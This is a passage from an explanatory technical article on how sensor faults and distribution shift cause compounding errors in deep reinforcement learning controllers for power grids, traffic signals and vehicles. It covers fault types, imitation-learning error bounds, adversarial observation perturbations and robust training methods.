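# Deep reinforcement learning in power grids, traffic signals and vehicles: how wrong sensor states lead to larger failures

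## How a learned controller acts on its sensor readings

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a total reward over many steps. Researchers have applied it to problems where decisions follow one another quickly and each one affects the next, such as keeping a power grid within its limits, timing traffic signals and steering a vehicle. The trained network chooses each action from its sensor readings, which can be wrong. Sometimes a wrong reading causes a single poor action that the next few decisions undo. At other times the poor action worsens the situation and leads to more poor actions, and the total harm is far larger than the first error alone would have caused.

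### The decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R) in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. S is the set of states the system can be in, and A is the set of actions the controller can take. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and R is the reward for taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. For a traffic signal, the state could be the number of vehicles waiting on each approach, and the action could be which approach gets a green light. The transition would then be how the queues grow or shrink, and the reward could be the negative of the total waiting time.

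One more number, the discount γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The controller should maximise the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

A reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of the same reward now if the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only about 0.003% if γ is 0.9. If the designers chose a low γ, training may therefore give almost no weight to a loss that builds up slowly after a sensor fault. The evaluation horizon, which is the number of decisions over which an evaluator counts the harm, also matters because a test that stops after ten steps can miss a failure at the thirteenth.

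A controller's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. Engineers commonly stop training before they deploy the policy. After that, the same input produces the same action, or the same odds of each action, even when the results are bad.

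The policy and the system it controls form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state from which the policy chooses the next one. A wrong vehicle count at a junction alters the green time, which alters the real queue, so the next count, even if accurate, measures a queue that the error helped to create. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, inject faults into recorded sensor histories, including readings from an electricity transformer and from 862 freeway sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, and measure how much the forecasts get worse. They score each forecast against a fixed future and leave out closed-loop effects, so a small forecasting error under some fault is weak evidence that a controller would survive the same fault.

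The tuple above assumes that the controller knows the state, but the controller has only an observation, which is what the sensors report of the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the environment's hidden world state, the observation derived from it, and the agent's internal state. The agent updates its internal state using each new observation and its last action, and the policy acts on that internal state. Simpler accounts use one letter, s, for all three, which is valid only if the observation fully reveals the world state. Otherwise the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process.

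A grid controller typically observes voltages, power flows and switch positions, and sets the switches or the generators' output. A traffic signal controller observes vehicle counts or queue lengths from detectors, and decides which movement gets green and for how long. *Anomalous State Sequence Modeling to Enhance Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Kweider, Abou Kassem and Sandouk, 2024) uses a simulator in which a driving policy observes the car's speed and position, nearby vehicles and the road boundaries, and decides how to steer and accelerate.

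Older work shows that incomplete observation can have almost no effect on a learned controller or make it fail completely. According to *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, methods built on Markov decision processes need complete observability, yet Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect from each action, copes well with small breaches of this requirement. However, it can oscillate even in some simple environments. In the survey's example of an agent looking for a printer, any fixed rule without memory needs an infinite number of steps on average to get there. A policy that remembers some earlier readings can draw on information that a memoryless one lacks.

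### Wrong readings and changed worlds

An "anomalous state" can mean a wrong sensor reading or an unusual environment. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish the two by which part of the decision process changes. A sensory anomaly changes the observations but not the environment's dynamics. If it hides enough information, it makes a fully observable problem partially observable. A semantic anomaly changes the transition probabilities, as when an experimenter alters gravity in a simulator.

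Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a controller meets in training and those it meets in use. It can make a controller perform poorly even when the sensors work. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone with a reinforcement-learning controller that beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew such drones. The account gives no sign of a broken sensor; the training had not covered the new course.

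A sensor fault and a real but unusual event can give the controller identical readings. A detector that reports no vehicles at half past eight on a weekday may have failed, or the police may have closed the road upstream. The controller should distrust the reading in the first case and act on it in the second. Sensory anomalies can also be deliberate, which adds a further difficulty. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an observation, chosen to make the policy act badly. The attacker picks the most harmful timing and direction they can find.

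Catalogues of sensor faults list much the same few faults under different names. In the table, x(t) is the true value at step t and y(t) is the sensor reading.

| Fault | What the sensor delivers | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch (spike) | y(t) = x(t) + a large error, at one step or a few | Momentary |
| Noise | y(t) = x(t) + a fresh random error at every step | Continuous |
| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b, with b constant | Until recalibration |
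| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + b(t), with b(t) growing a little at every step | Until recalibration |
| Frozen sensor | y(t) = the same value at every step | Until a reset or repair |
| Missing data | No reading; the controller needs a rule for what to put in its place | From one step to a long outage |

These faults differ as sharply in duration as in size. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates faulty accelerometers, treats spikes as single events and most other faults as prolonged. Faults also differ in how easily they can be detected. *Tureis* (2026), on sensors in smart homes, distinguishes faults that shut the sensor down from faults that leave it running and sending wrong data. A shutdown gives the engineer something to detect, but Windmann and colleagues note that readings from a biased or frozen channel can still look plausible.

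Much of the testing has used the mildest of these faults. Nasvytis and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks inject noise that is independent from one step to the next, whereas dust on a robot's camera lens causes the same systematic error in a whole series of readings. *MEMBOT* (2025), which concerns robots that lose sensors intermittently, similarly criticizes tests that leave out lasting outages. Independent errors partly cancel over successive steps, but persistent errors keep pushing the system the same way, so even a slight one can eventually do serious damage.

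### One system, four faults

An illustrative example makes the difference concrete. Its numbers come from no real grid, junction or vehicle. Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its desired value of 0, and let the system follow

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t),

where u is the controller's action. Left alone, a deviation grows by 20% a step. The policy is u = −0.9 times the reading while the reading lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, where nobody ever trained it, the policy responds feebly, with −0.1 times the reading. When the readings are correct, then, a deviation inside the trained range shrinks to 0.3 of its size at every step (1.2 − 0.9), and a deviation outside it grows by a factor of 1.1 (1.2 − 0.1).

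The table follows x through four different faults.

| Step | One false reading of 0.5 | Constant bias of 0.5 | Sensor frozen at 0 | One reading with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.450 | −0.450 | 0.120 | 1.050 |
| 2 | −0.135 | −0.585 | 0.144 | 1.155 |
| 3 | −0.041 | −0.626 | 0.173 | 1.271 |
| 5 | −0.004 | −0.641 | 0.249 | 1.537 |
| 10 | about 0 | −0.643 | 0.619 | 2.476 |
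| 13 | about 0 | −0.643 | 1.070 | 3.295 |

A single false reading is harmless when the readings after it are correct. If the system is at x = 0 but the sensor reports 0.5, the policy pushes x down to −0.45 to correct a deviation that did not exist. Once the readings are correct again, the policy removes 70% of the remaining deviation at each step, so x moves to −0.135, then to about −0.04, and soon to nearly 0.

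A constant sensor bias causes the same error in the policy's action at every step, and the system settles where the error and the correction balance. If the sensor reads x(t) + 0.5 instead of x(t), the system becomes x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t) − 0.45 and settles at −0.45/0.7, or about −0.64. The sensor then reads about −0.14, so the system appears nearly on target when its true deviation is more than four times as large.

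The standing offset is about 1.29 times the bias, so a bias above 0.78 moves the system beyond −1, outside the trained range. The false readings still fall inside that range, so the policy still responds strongly and holds the system there. When a technician fixes the sensor, the policy receives correct readings from a region where it never learned to act. It responds with only half the force needed to hold the deviation steady (0.1 per unit instead of 0.2), so the deviation grows. A slow sensor drift leads to the same failure, without a jump that anyone would notice.

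A real machine can fail completely where this arithmetic predicts a tolerable steady offset. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026), a four-legged robot was meant to walk at half a metre per second under a learned policy. A constant bias of 0.3 radians per second in its gyroscope prevented it from walking in all 16 episodes.

When the sensor is frozen at 0, the policy does nothing, so a deviation x of 0.1 grows on its own to 0.62 in 10 steps and passes 1 at step 13. If the sensor recovers at step 12, x is 0.89 and the policy cuts it to 0.27 in one move. If it recovers at step 13, x is 1.07 and keeps growing even with perfect readings. Missing data has the same effect if the software fills the gap with zeros.

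Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, measured a comparable delay on robot arms. Their controllers, π0.5 and GR00T, are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movement commands, so the result applies to grids and signals only by analogy. When the wrist camera froze, the commands during the first 20 steps were almost the same as with a working camera (a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 means the same direction). Between steps 50 and 79, the similarity was only −0.10 to 0.07, meaning the commands were no longer related to the correct ones. A black image could change the commands immediately. In one set of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 95.3% of episodes with working cameras, in 69.3% when the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, and in none when it froze at the start. GR00T succeeded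 in 26% when the camera froze after the gripper had closed.

The reading with the wrong sign should worry a designer most, because a fault that lasts one step causes a failure that does not end. At x = 0.5 the sensor reports −0.5, so the policy adds 0.45 when it should have subtracted it. The system's own growth takes x from 0.5 to 0.6 in the same step, so x ends at 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. Every reading after that is correct, but x still grows by 10% a step because the fault has pushed the true state outside the range in which the policy learned to act. The same fault at x = 0.47 takes the system to 0.987, from which it recovers, but at x = 0.48 it takes the system to 1.008, from which it does not.

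On inputs unlike its training data, a policy does whatever its network happens to compute. This is not necessarily the weak response assumed in the example, and sometimes it is worse than having no sensor at all. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) reports on robot policies that learned from complete depth images and then had to work with images full of holes. A hole rate of 0.5% lowered their success rates by 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on which network encoded the images. At the real camera's hole rate, two of the three policies did significantly worse than policies that had never had depth (before correction for multiple comparisons). Success fell most for the policies whose encoders drew the most information from depth.

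So the outcome depends on how long the fault lasts, the range of training, and the system's own stability. In the example, replacing 1.2 with 0.8 makes deviations die out on their own. The frozen sensor is then harmless, and the deviation of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01 in 10 steps. The wrong sign now takes x from 0.5 to 0.85, which is inside the trained range, and deviations would shrink even outside that range. If 1.2 is replaced with 2 instead, x grows by 10% a step inside the trained range even with a faultless sensor. This is a semantic anomaly, which sensor maintenance cannot fix.

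The example has one sensor, but real controllers usually have several, and the others can sometimes compensate when one fails. In ten trials on a physical arm with a blacked-out scene camera, Suh and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded nine times when it also received the robot's joint state and never when it did not. The joint state helped less when the scene camera was frozen, and the arm succeeded five times. When the wrist camera was blacked out or frozen, the arm failed even with the joint state.

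### Three views of the danger

People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about how learned controllers will behave in practice. Some expect errors to grow with each decision unless something stops them. They regard the sign error as typical, because an early mistake leads the controller into states its training never covered, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. This is called compounding error, and formal results tie its growth to the horizon, which is the number of decisions in the task.

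Feedback and good training may correct most errors. The closed loop corrected the effect of the single false reading, and a designer could have fixed the sign error by training the policy out to 2 instead of 1, since a firm response at 1.05 brings the system back to 0.315 in one step. Further learning during use may also help. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), a shifted sensor reading left simulated walkers unable to move, and some of them recovered close to their original performance once the experimenters switched learning back on. In a power grid, though, damage could occur before the controller recovers.

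The third view is that safety should not depend on the learned controller at all. Its supporters want either a shield, which is a separate check that blocks or replaces actions that break a safety rule, or a fallback, which is a simpler controller or a person that takes over when the learned controller is not trusted. Engineers have built guardrails of this kind by combining control theory with machine learning, though the National Academies caution that the complexity of most robotics problems limits where such techniques apply. A shield also can't protect against a frozen sensor if it relies on that same sensor. In the example, a rule that trips when the reading exceeds 1 never trips while the sensor is frozen at 0, however far the true value has moved.

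Much of the disagreement depends on facts about particular systems. These include how many steps pass before a fault takes a real grid, junction or car outside the range of training, and whether anything detects the fault sooner. It also matters whether the system drifts towards or away from safety when the controller does nothing, and whether the shield has its own source of information. If a storm or a software fault cuts off sensor readings to a hundred controllers in the same minute, the outcome also depends on whether there is enough fallback for all of them.

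## The view that errors grow with each decision

Most of the evidence for this view comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions rather than by trial and error. The recordings show which situations the training covered, so researchers can compare the network's behaviour in those situations with its behaviour in others.

### Training on good driving alone

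ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training it on 1,200 artificial road images, after which it drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. He planned to train later versions on real images while a person drove, and he warned that the network would need examples of how to get back to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

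Pomerleau's follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, gives the reason. A person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, so the training data contain no off-centre images and no corrective steering commands. When the network drives on its own, it eventually strays from the centre and needs a response that nobody has demonstrated.

Pomerleau used software to generate the missing examples. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the steering command to suit each apparent position. With these 14 extra images per frame, the network needed only about five minutes of human driving for training, and could then drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. The method worked because Pomerleau knew in advance what a mistake would look like (the van is up to 1.75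 metres to one side) and how to correct it. Such a list would be harder to write for a power grid, where thousands of different mistakes are possible.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned the same concern into a theorem. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let e be the imitator's average error rate, measured on the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

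J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²e.

Let e₁, e₂, …, e_T be the imitator's error rates at each step on the expert's states, and let e be their average, so they add up to Te. Until its first mistake, the imitator has acted exactly as the expert would, so it is still in the expert's states, and the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most e_t. After that mistake, the imitator may be in states the expert never visited, where its measured error rate doesn't predict its behaviour. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at that step and at every later one, which is at most T in all. The extra loss is therefore at most T(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T), or T²e.

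With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10 units. If errors did not affect later states, it would be Te, or 0.1.

A policy can reach the expected cost of 10. An imitator that errs 10% of the time at the first step and never again on the expert's states has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. If a first-step mistake ruins the whole run, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Spreading the same error rate evenly over the 100 steps lowers the worst expected cost to about 4.9. In that case, about 90% of runs contain no mistake and the rest lose 51 of their 100 steps on average, so a test engineer who watches ten runs could easily see nothing wrong.

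### Corrections on the learner's own states

More demonstrations of the same kind do not fix this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting different data instead. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
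2. The policy runs the system itself, and the experimenters record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process repeats from step 2.

The bound changes because the error rate now refers to the states that the learner itself visits. If a policy has error rate e on its own states, then

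J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTe,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT to find a policy that comes close to this guarantee.

If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 1 unit, u is 1 and the extra cost in the example falls from 10 back to 0.1. If even the expert cannot undo a mistake, u can be as large as T and the extra cost can again reach 10. The expert's corrections are then of little use. Ross and colleagues expect u to be small in the many problems where the expert recovers within a few steps.

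Their experiments fit this account. In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, a policy trained only on the human's laps fell off just as often when it was given more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. A policy trained with DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed the character right against an obstacle. DAgger's later rounds included this situation, and the policy learned to get free.

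In a third experiment, each decision had much less effect on later inputs. A model read handwritten words letter by letter, and a mistake only meant that the next prediction received the wrong previous letter as one of its inputs. Ordinary training gave 83.6% correct letters and DAgger 85.5%. The gain was small, as one would expect if compounding depends on how strongly each decision affects the next input.

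### Readings chosen by an adversary

In all these cases the policy chooses badly from correct observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) deals with false observations. Its state-adversarial Markov decision process adds to the usual tuple a set B(s), for each true state s, of the readings that an adversary may put in its place. For a car, B(s) could contain every position within the error of its GPS receiver. The adversary picks a reading ν(s) from this set and the policy chooses its action from ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. The car may therefore hit a wall while following a route that would have been safe from the position it was given.

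The adversary here always picks the most damaging reading, whereas an ordinary partially observable process assigns a fixed probability to each one. The adversary's choices can reverse the ranking of policies. In a three-state example, the policy that is best with correct readings gets no reward under attack, while one that acts at random still gets some. Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, so a designer may have to give up performance in some states to protect others.

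Their bound on the damage compares V(s), the expected total reward from state s with correct readings, with Ṽ(s), the same quantity under the worst readings:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × D, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × max|R|.

Here γ is the discount factor and max|R| is the largest absolute reward from a single step. D measures how much a false reading can change the policy's choice of action. It is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for any reading the adversary may substitute. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no action has a nonzero probability in both cases.

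For γ = 0.99, the fraction γ/(1−γ)² is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so α is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802 times max|R|. The total discounted reward always lies between −100 and +100 times max|R|, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times max|R|. The bound exceeds this limit, and therefore gives no information, once D is above 200/19,802, or about 1%. For γ = 0.9, α is 182 times max|R| and the limit is 20 times max|R|, so the bound is informative up to a D of about 11%. For a deterministic policy, the bound gives no information once any permitted reading changes the action, because D is then 1.

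The constant contains a square for the same reason that T²e does. A discount factor γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps. An error can occur at any of these steps, and each error can affect every later step.

The true worst case can be severe even when the bound is loose. In an invented system, the reward is 1 per step until the policy takes one forbidden action, and −1 per step from then on. If false readings raise the chance of that action from 0 to 1% per step, the expected loss at γ = 0.99 is about 100 out of a possible 200. The bound gives 198, only about twice the expected loss. Most real systems would lose less than this one, but the bound has to hold for every system. Researchers have mainly used it to justify training policies whose actions change little when their readings change.

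### Exponential error in a stable system

The quadratic bound counts an action as wrong unless it matches the expert's exactly. This makes sense for a traffic signal with four phases to choose from. But a network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches exactly, so its e is close to 1 and the bound is close to T², even though the most it can lose is T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures how far the imitator's action is from the expert's, and its result is considerably worse than quadratic.

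They start from a system that looks safe. If two copies of it begin in different states x and x′ and receive different inputs u and u′, the gap between them obeys

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

where the sum runs over steps k from 1 to t, C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. In words, the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. This holds both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The imitator is "simple", which means that it has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any noise in its actions is the same in every state.

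Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for some families of such systems, a simple imitator can copy the expert's demonstrations with only a small error, but any simple imitator makes a much larger error when it controls at least one system in the family. The larger error is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the small one, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

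The proof rests on two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. With one of the parameter values that the construction allows, and with p and q for the two parts of the state, they are

System 1: p(t+1) = 1.4p + 0.6q + u_p, and q(t+1) = −0.6p + 0.2q + u_q

System 2: p(t+1) = −0.9p + 0.6q + u_p, and q(t+1) = 0.2q + u_q.

Both systems return to zero if left alone. System 1 does so only because of q. On its own, p would grow by 40% a step, but a positive p pushes q down, and q then pulls p back.

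Each system has its own expert. Both experts add −0.6q to the input u_p to cancel the effect of q on p, and both would respond correctly to a deviation in p, though in opposite directions. But p stays at zero in the demonstrations that include movement in q, so the recordings look the same for both systems and don't show how to respond to a deviation in p.

An imitator that copies the demonstrations also has to add −0.6q, which removes the link that kept system 1 stable. If it responds to p by adding a times p, then p is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2. A deviation shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. That interval is 2 wide and the two multipliers are 2.3 apart, so no value of a works for both systems. The best choice, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15% a step in either system. The rest of the construction creates the first small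 deviation in p by using a part of the expert's behaviour that no finite set of recordings fully determines.

Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not reproduce the demonstrations. An engineer who knew the dynamics could rule out the unstable policies. A policy with memory can also avoid instability. In a one-dimensional version where only a sign is unknown, it can compare two successive states, work out the sign and cancel the deviation at the next step.

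Simchowitz and colleagues also ran several imitation methods on a system of this kind. The expert keeps one coordinate at zero, and they measured error as the largest deviation in that coordinate so far. Ordinary behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action from the state, did badly, and its error built up over time. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise in stages from a random starting point, did better, especially when it predicted four or eight actions at a time and carried them all out without using new observations. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy.

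During one training run of behaviour cloning, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse when it controlled the system. Anyone who chose the final version by its held-out error would have chosen one of the worse policies.

Researchers are still investigating why chunks help. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute the benefit to the stability of the system while each chunk runs. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested several explanations on a benchmark of 90 simulated robot tasks. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error. But a policy that chose one action at a time, from an observation several steps old, succeeded at least as often as one that used chunks, so committing to a whole sequence was not necessary on those tasks. Chunks could also harm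 a controller with unreliable sensors, because a chunk that starts from a false reading runs to its end even if the next reading is correct.

The exponential result has an exception. Plain behaviour cloning works if the expert stabilises the system, the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying along a thin path, and the training error is small enough. The bound then contains the factor H instead of 1.05ᴴ, even if the system would be unstable when left alone. Adding random noise to the expert's actions can produce such data in a fully controllable system. Pomerleau's shifted images served a similar purpose. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) covers both remedies, chunks and exploratory data.

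Without that spread, errors can be even worse in a system that is unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in such systems errors can grow by a factor of 2ᴴ over H steps, or about 1,000 after ten steps, under any policy, including one with memory. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, but the number required grows only with the logarithm of H.

### Where the argument is weakest

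None of these theorems predicts how a particular grid or junction will behave. T²e and the state-adversarial bound are upper limits, and a system can stay far below them. The exponential results are lower limits, but only for systems that researchers designed to be difficult. They prove that stability alone does not guarantee safety, but they do not show how often real systems resemble these.

How fast errors grow also depends on the type of action. With a finite list of actions, errors grow at most polynomially with the number of decisions, and Simchowitz and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that a suitable training objective can entirely remove the harm from making more decisions. A traffic signal that picks the next phase, or a grid controller that opens and closes switches, is closer to this case. The results showing exponential growth are more of a concern for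 continuous actions, such as setting steering angles and generator outputs.

A larger gap is that these results concern imitation from fixed recordings. The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues extend to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged actions and rewards, but not to training that interacts with the environment. A policy trained in a simulator makes its own mistakes there and earns more reward if it recovers from them, so it learns much of what an expert would teach it under DAgger. Simchowitz and colleagues list the benefits and limits of such interaction as an open question. Someone who expects errors to grow can answer that this training covers only the situations the simulator produces. If the simulated sensors always work, the policy may never encounter the states that a long sensor fault leads to.

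Imitation errors also differ from sensor faults. The error rate e describes how well a network has learned, and better training can reduce it. A broken detector misleads even a policy that is perfectly accurate on the expert's states. A technician can fix a sensor fault by repairing the detector, but an imitator's errors remain until someone retrains it.

The state-adversarial process covers false readings only if they depend solely on the current state and stay within B(s). A small constant bias meets both conditions, but a frozen sensor meets neither, because its reading depends on when it froze and the gap to the true value can grow past any limit the designer expected. A detector that fails at random will also rarely produce the most harmful reading at the most harmful moment, so the adversary's worst case overstates the danger of most natural faults.

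The danger of leaving the states that training covered still applies to sensor faults, since a false reading can push the system out of them just as an imitator's own mistake can. The single wrong-sign reading did so in the four-fault example. Once the sensor works again, any further damage depends on something like u, the loss that remains even if a competent controller takes over at once. At a quiet junction, that might be a minute's extra delay. If the false reading has already caused a switching action that overloads a line and trips it, even an expert operator has to run a weaker grid.

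## The view that feedback and training correct errors

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound allows for a mistake that spoils every step after it. But if the controller removes part of every deviation, the cost of one mistake has a ceiling that does not depend on the horizon. Suppose an error pushes the system a distance d off target, and each later step leaves a fraction r of the deviation, with r below 1. All the deviations together then add up to

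d + rd + r²d + … = d/(1 − r).

For r = 0.3, the factor in the four-fault example, the total is 1.43d, and less than 1% of the deviation remains after four steps. For r = 0.95, the total is 20d, and the deviation takes 90 steps to fall below 1% of its initial size. Running the controller for a million steps would not increase either total.

If every step adds an error of size d in the same direction, the deviation never exceeds d/(1 − r). The total deviation over T steps is then at most Td/(1 − r), which grows in proportion to T rather than T². Independent random errors with standard deviation d produce smaller deviations, whose standard deviation levels off at d/√(1 − r²), or 3.2d for r = 0.95.

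*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* uses a more general bound of this kind, C/(1 − ρ), and compares this stability to an expert's ability to recover from a mistake. The condition applies to the learned policy and the system together. Simchowitz and colleagues' two systems and their experts were stable, but the imitator still made deviations grow. The condition also depends on the sensors. In the four-fault example, r was 0.3 with a working sensor and 1.2 with a frozen one. People who expect feedback to correct errors therefore rely on training to keep r below 1 over a wide range of states and, as far as possible, when readings are wrong.

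### Learning from its own mistakes

Most of the experiments below train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. The current policy runs the simulator, with some randomness in its actions.
2. For each action, the algorithm compares the reward that followed with the reward it expected from that state.
3. It makes actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy.
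4. It discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

The data from step 1 include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, and step 3 reinforces the actions that get it out of them. In the four-fault example, such training could have corrected the weak response beyond 1, because the policy would sometimes have pushed harder there by chance and earned more reward.

However, a policy that is already good rarely reaches very bad states. If the random part of each action has a standard deviation of 0.2 and r is 0.3, the deviation passes 1 in either direction about once in 540,000 steps. A training run of two million steps would contain about four such steps, which gives the policy very little to learn from. A designer can provide more examples by starting some episodes in bad states or by randomly disturbing the system.

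In imitation learning, added noise can also teach a network to correct errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* analyses a method in which the system executes the expert's commands with added noise but records them without it. The network therefore learns from examples of the expert correcting small deviations. The system also makes some recordings with no noise in the execution, because the noisy ones drift away from the expert's normal path. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

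### Training with faulty sensors

The simplest way to prepare a policy for broken sensors is to break the simulated ones at random. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly picks a sensor and the type, size, starting time and duration of its fault. The policy receives the faulty reading, while the simulator computes the next state and the reward from the true state. Over many episodes, training favours actions that do well on average across the faults the simulator picks.

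That average can favour one fault at the expense of another. An example is the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), with the policy u = −k times the reading, now over the whole range. With a perfect sensor, the best k is 1.2, which removes any deviation in one step. If the sensor has independent noise and nothing else disturbs the system, the k that keeps the deviation smallest is about 0.37. The table compares the two policies.

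| | k = 1.2 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation left after one step, correct readings | 0% | 83% |
| Typical deviation under random noise of 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Standing deviation under a constant bias of 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Training with noise nearly halves the effect of noise but nearly doubles the effect of a constant bias. A designer who tested the policy only with noise would not see that it had become more sensitive to bias.

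Sensor dropout is a special case in which the simulator removes a whole channel, for one step or for a long stretch. The simulator replaces the reading with a fixed value and, in a careful design, sets a flag that marks the channel as missing. Without the flag, the policy receives the same input for a missing vehicle count as for an empty road. Training with dropout makes the policy rely more on other sensors that carry the same information, so it helps only if such sensors exist. It may also help less when a sensor freezes, because a frozen sensor raises no flag.

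A policy that remembers its last readings and actions has another way to recognise faults. It can learn that a sudden jump is probably a glitch, or that a reading that stays the same after several strong actions is probably frozen. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows the benefit of memory in a small grid world with a target and several traps, where an adversary can report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The best memoryless policy for correct readings then repeatedly walks into a trap. This policy contains no neural network, so the failure can't come from a badly trained one. A controller with eight internal memory states gets almost the full reward against the same adversary.

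A policy with memory still needs to be trained with false readings. One policy for a simulated four-legged robot used a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that carries information from step to step. Because it was trained without false readings, its score fell from 5,696 with correct readings to −513 under the worst attack.

Adversarial training uses faults chosen to do harm instead of random ones. In its early form, the trainer computes a damaging reading at each step, gives it to the policy and continues with the usual updates. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that this could make the policy much worse. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper scored 3,168 after ordinary training, but 174 after training with attacks in half of the steps, even when tested with correct readings.

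### Limiting the response to a small change

Zhang and colleagues' alternative in 2020 was a penalty, derived from their state-adversarial bound, on policies whose actions change a lot when their readings change a little. For a single continuous action with mean μ(s) and variance σ², the penalty is

κ × ½ × the sum over visited states s of max over ŝ in B(s) of [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]²/σ².

For each state in the training data, the algorithm searches the permitted readings ŝ for the one that changes the action most. It adds the square of that change to the training loss, with κ setting its weight relative to ordinary reward. Plain gradient steps from the true reading don't work because the change and its gradient are both zero there, so the algorithm either adds random noise to the steps or calculates bounds on the network's output over all of B(s). When the policy chooses from a finite list of actions,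 as many signal and switching controllers do, the penalty applies if any permitted reading brings another action's estimated value too close to the best action's.

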